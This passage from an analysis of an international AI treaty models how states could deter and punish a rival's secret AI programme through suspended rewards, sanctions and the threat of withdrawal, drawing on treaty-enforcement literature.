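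Whatever B suspends, it should keep monitoring and containment in place. If monitoring stopped, each state's payoff would fall from 4 to 3, and B would lose sight of A's declared data centres just when it most wanted to watch them. If B relaxed its own containment rules, it would endanger its own population. Gilligan distinguishes between benefits that states can withhold from one country and those that reach everyone. Chips, test methods and research are of the first kind, so B can withhold them from A alone.

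Suppose these rewards are worth 2 a year to A, and B suspends them for two years, so A loses 4. If breaking the core saved A only 1, a detection chance above 25 per cent would deter it. But if the secret programme also gave A a military or economic advantage worth 10, A would gain 11, and even a six-year suspension would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 92 per cent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that an AI race could give the winner a lasting monopoly. A state that expected such a monopoly would not fear losing a few years of rewards, and a leading power would need its rival's chips and research less than other members would.

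Joint measures have worked in some fields. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe rules that required oil tankers to carry equipment to reduce pollution. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a single day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers complied. A port loses little by detaining one ship, but if A makes most of the world's best AI chips, states that stop buying them will hurt their own companies as well as A's.

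A leading power can also obstruct the bodies that enforce a treaty. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge recount how the United States, under Presidents Obama and Trump, blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. By December 2019 the body had one judge left and needed three to hear a case. The draft guards against this by denying the accused state a vote and by letting the depositary appoint conciliators when a party refuses to name them. State A could still press its allies and customers to vote against the measures. The other parties would have a better chance if they targeted the company behind the breach and barred its products from their markets, as ports do with tankers. If A's army ran the site, they could punish only its contractors. This step would probably fail against A itself.

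B's strongest threat is to withdraw. If B left, the treaty would be worth nothing to A, a loss of 4 a year. The threat is credible because B gets −2 if it stays while A cheats and deceives the sensors, and 0 if it leaves. But withdrawal also ends B's right to monitor A, and the remaining members could do little about the two largest programmes. A could leave too. Helfer (2005) observes in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal clauses are pervasive. A leading power would be unlikely to sign a treaty without one.

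Wide support would not keep A and B in the treaty. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2025) finds that treaties adopted by overwhelming consensus have often proved fragile. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three arms treaties between rivals that states have abandoned, on intermediate-range missiles, surveillance flights and conventional forces in Europe. The draft would therefore keep the duty to report incidents in force for five years after a state leaves. A and B could each ignore this duty, but each would still have a reason to tell the other that an escaped system was not a deliberate attack.
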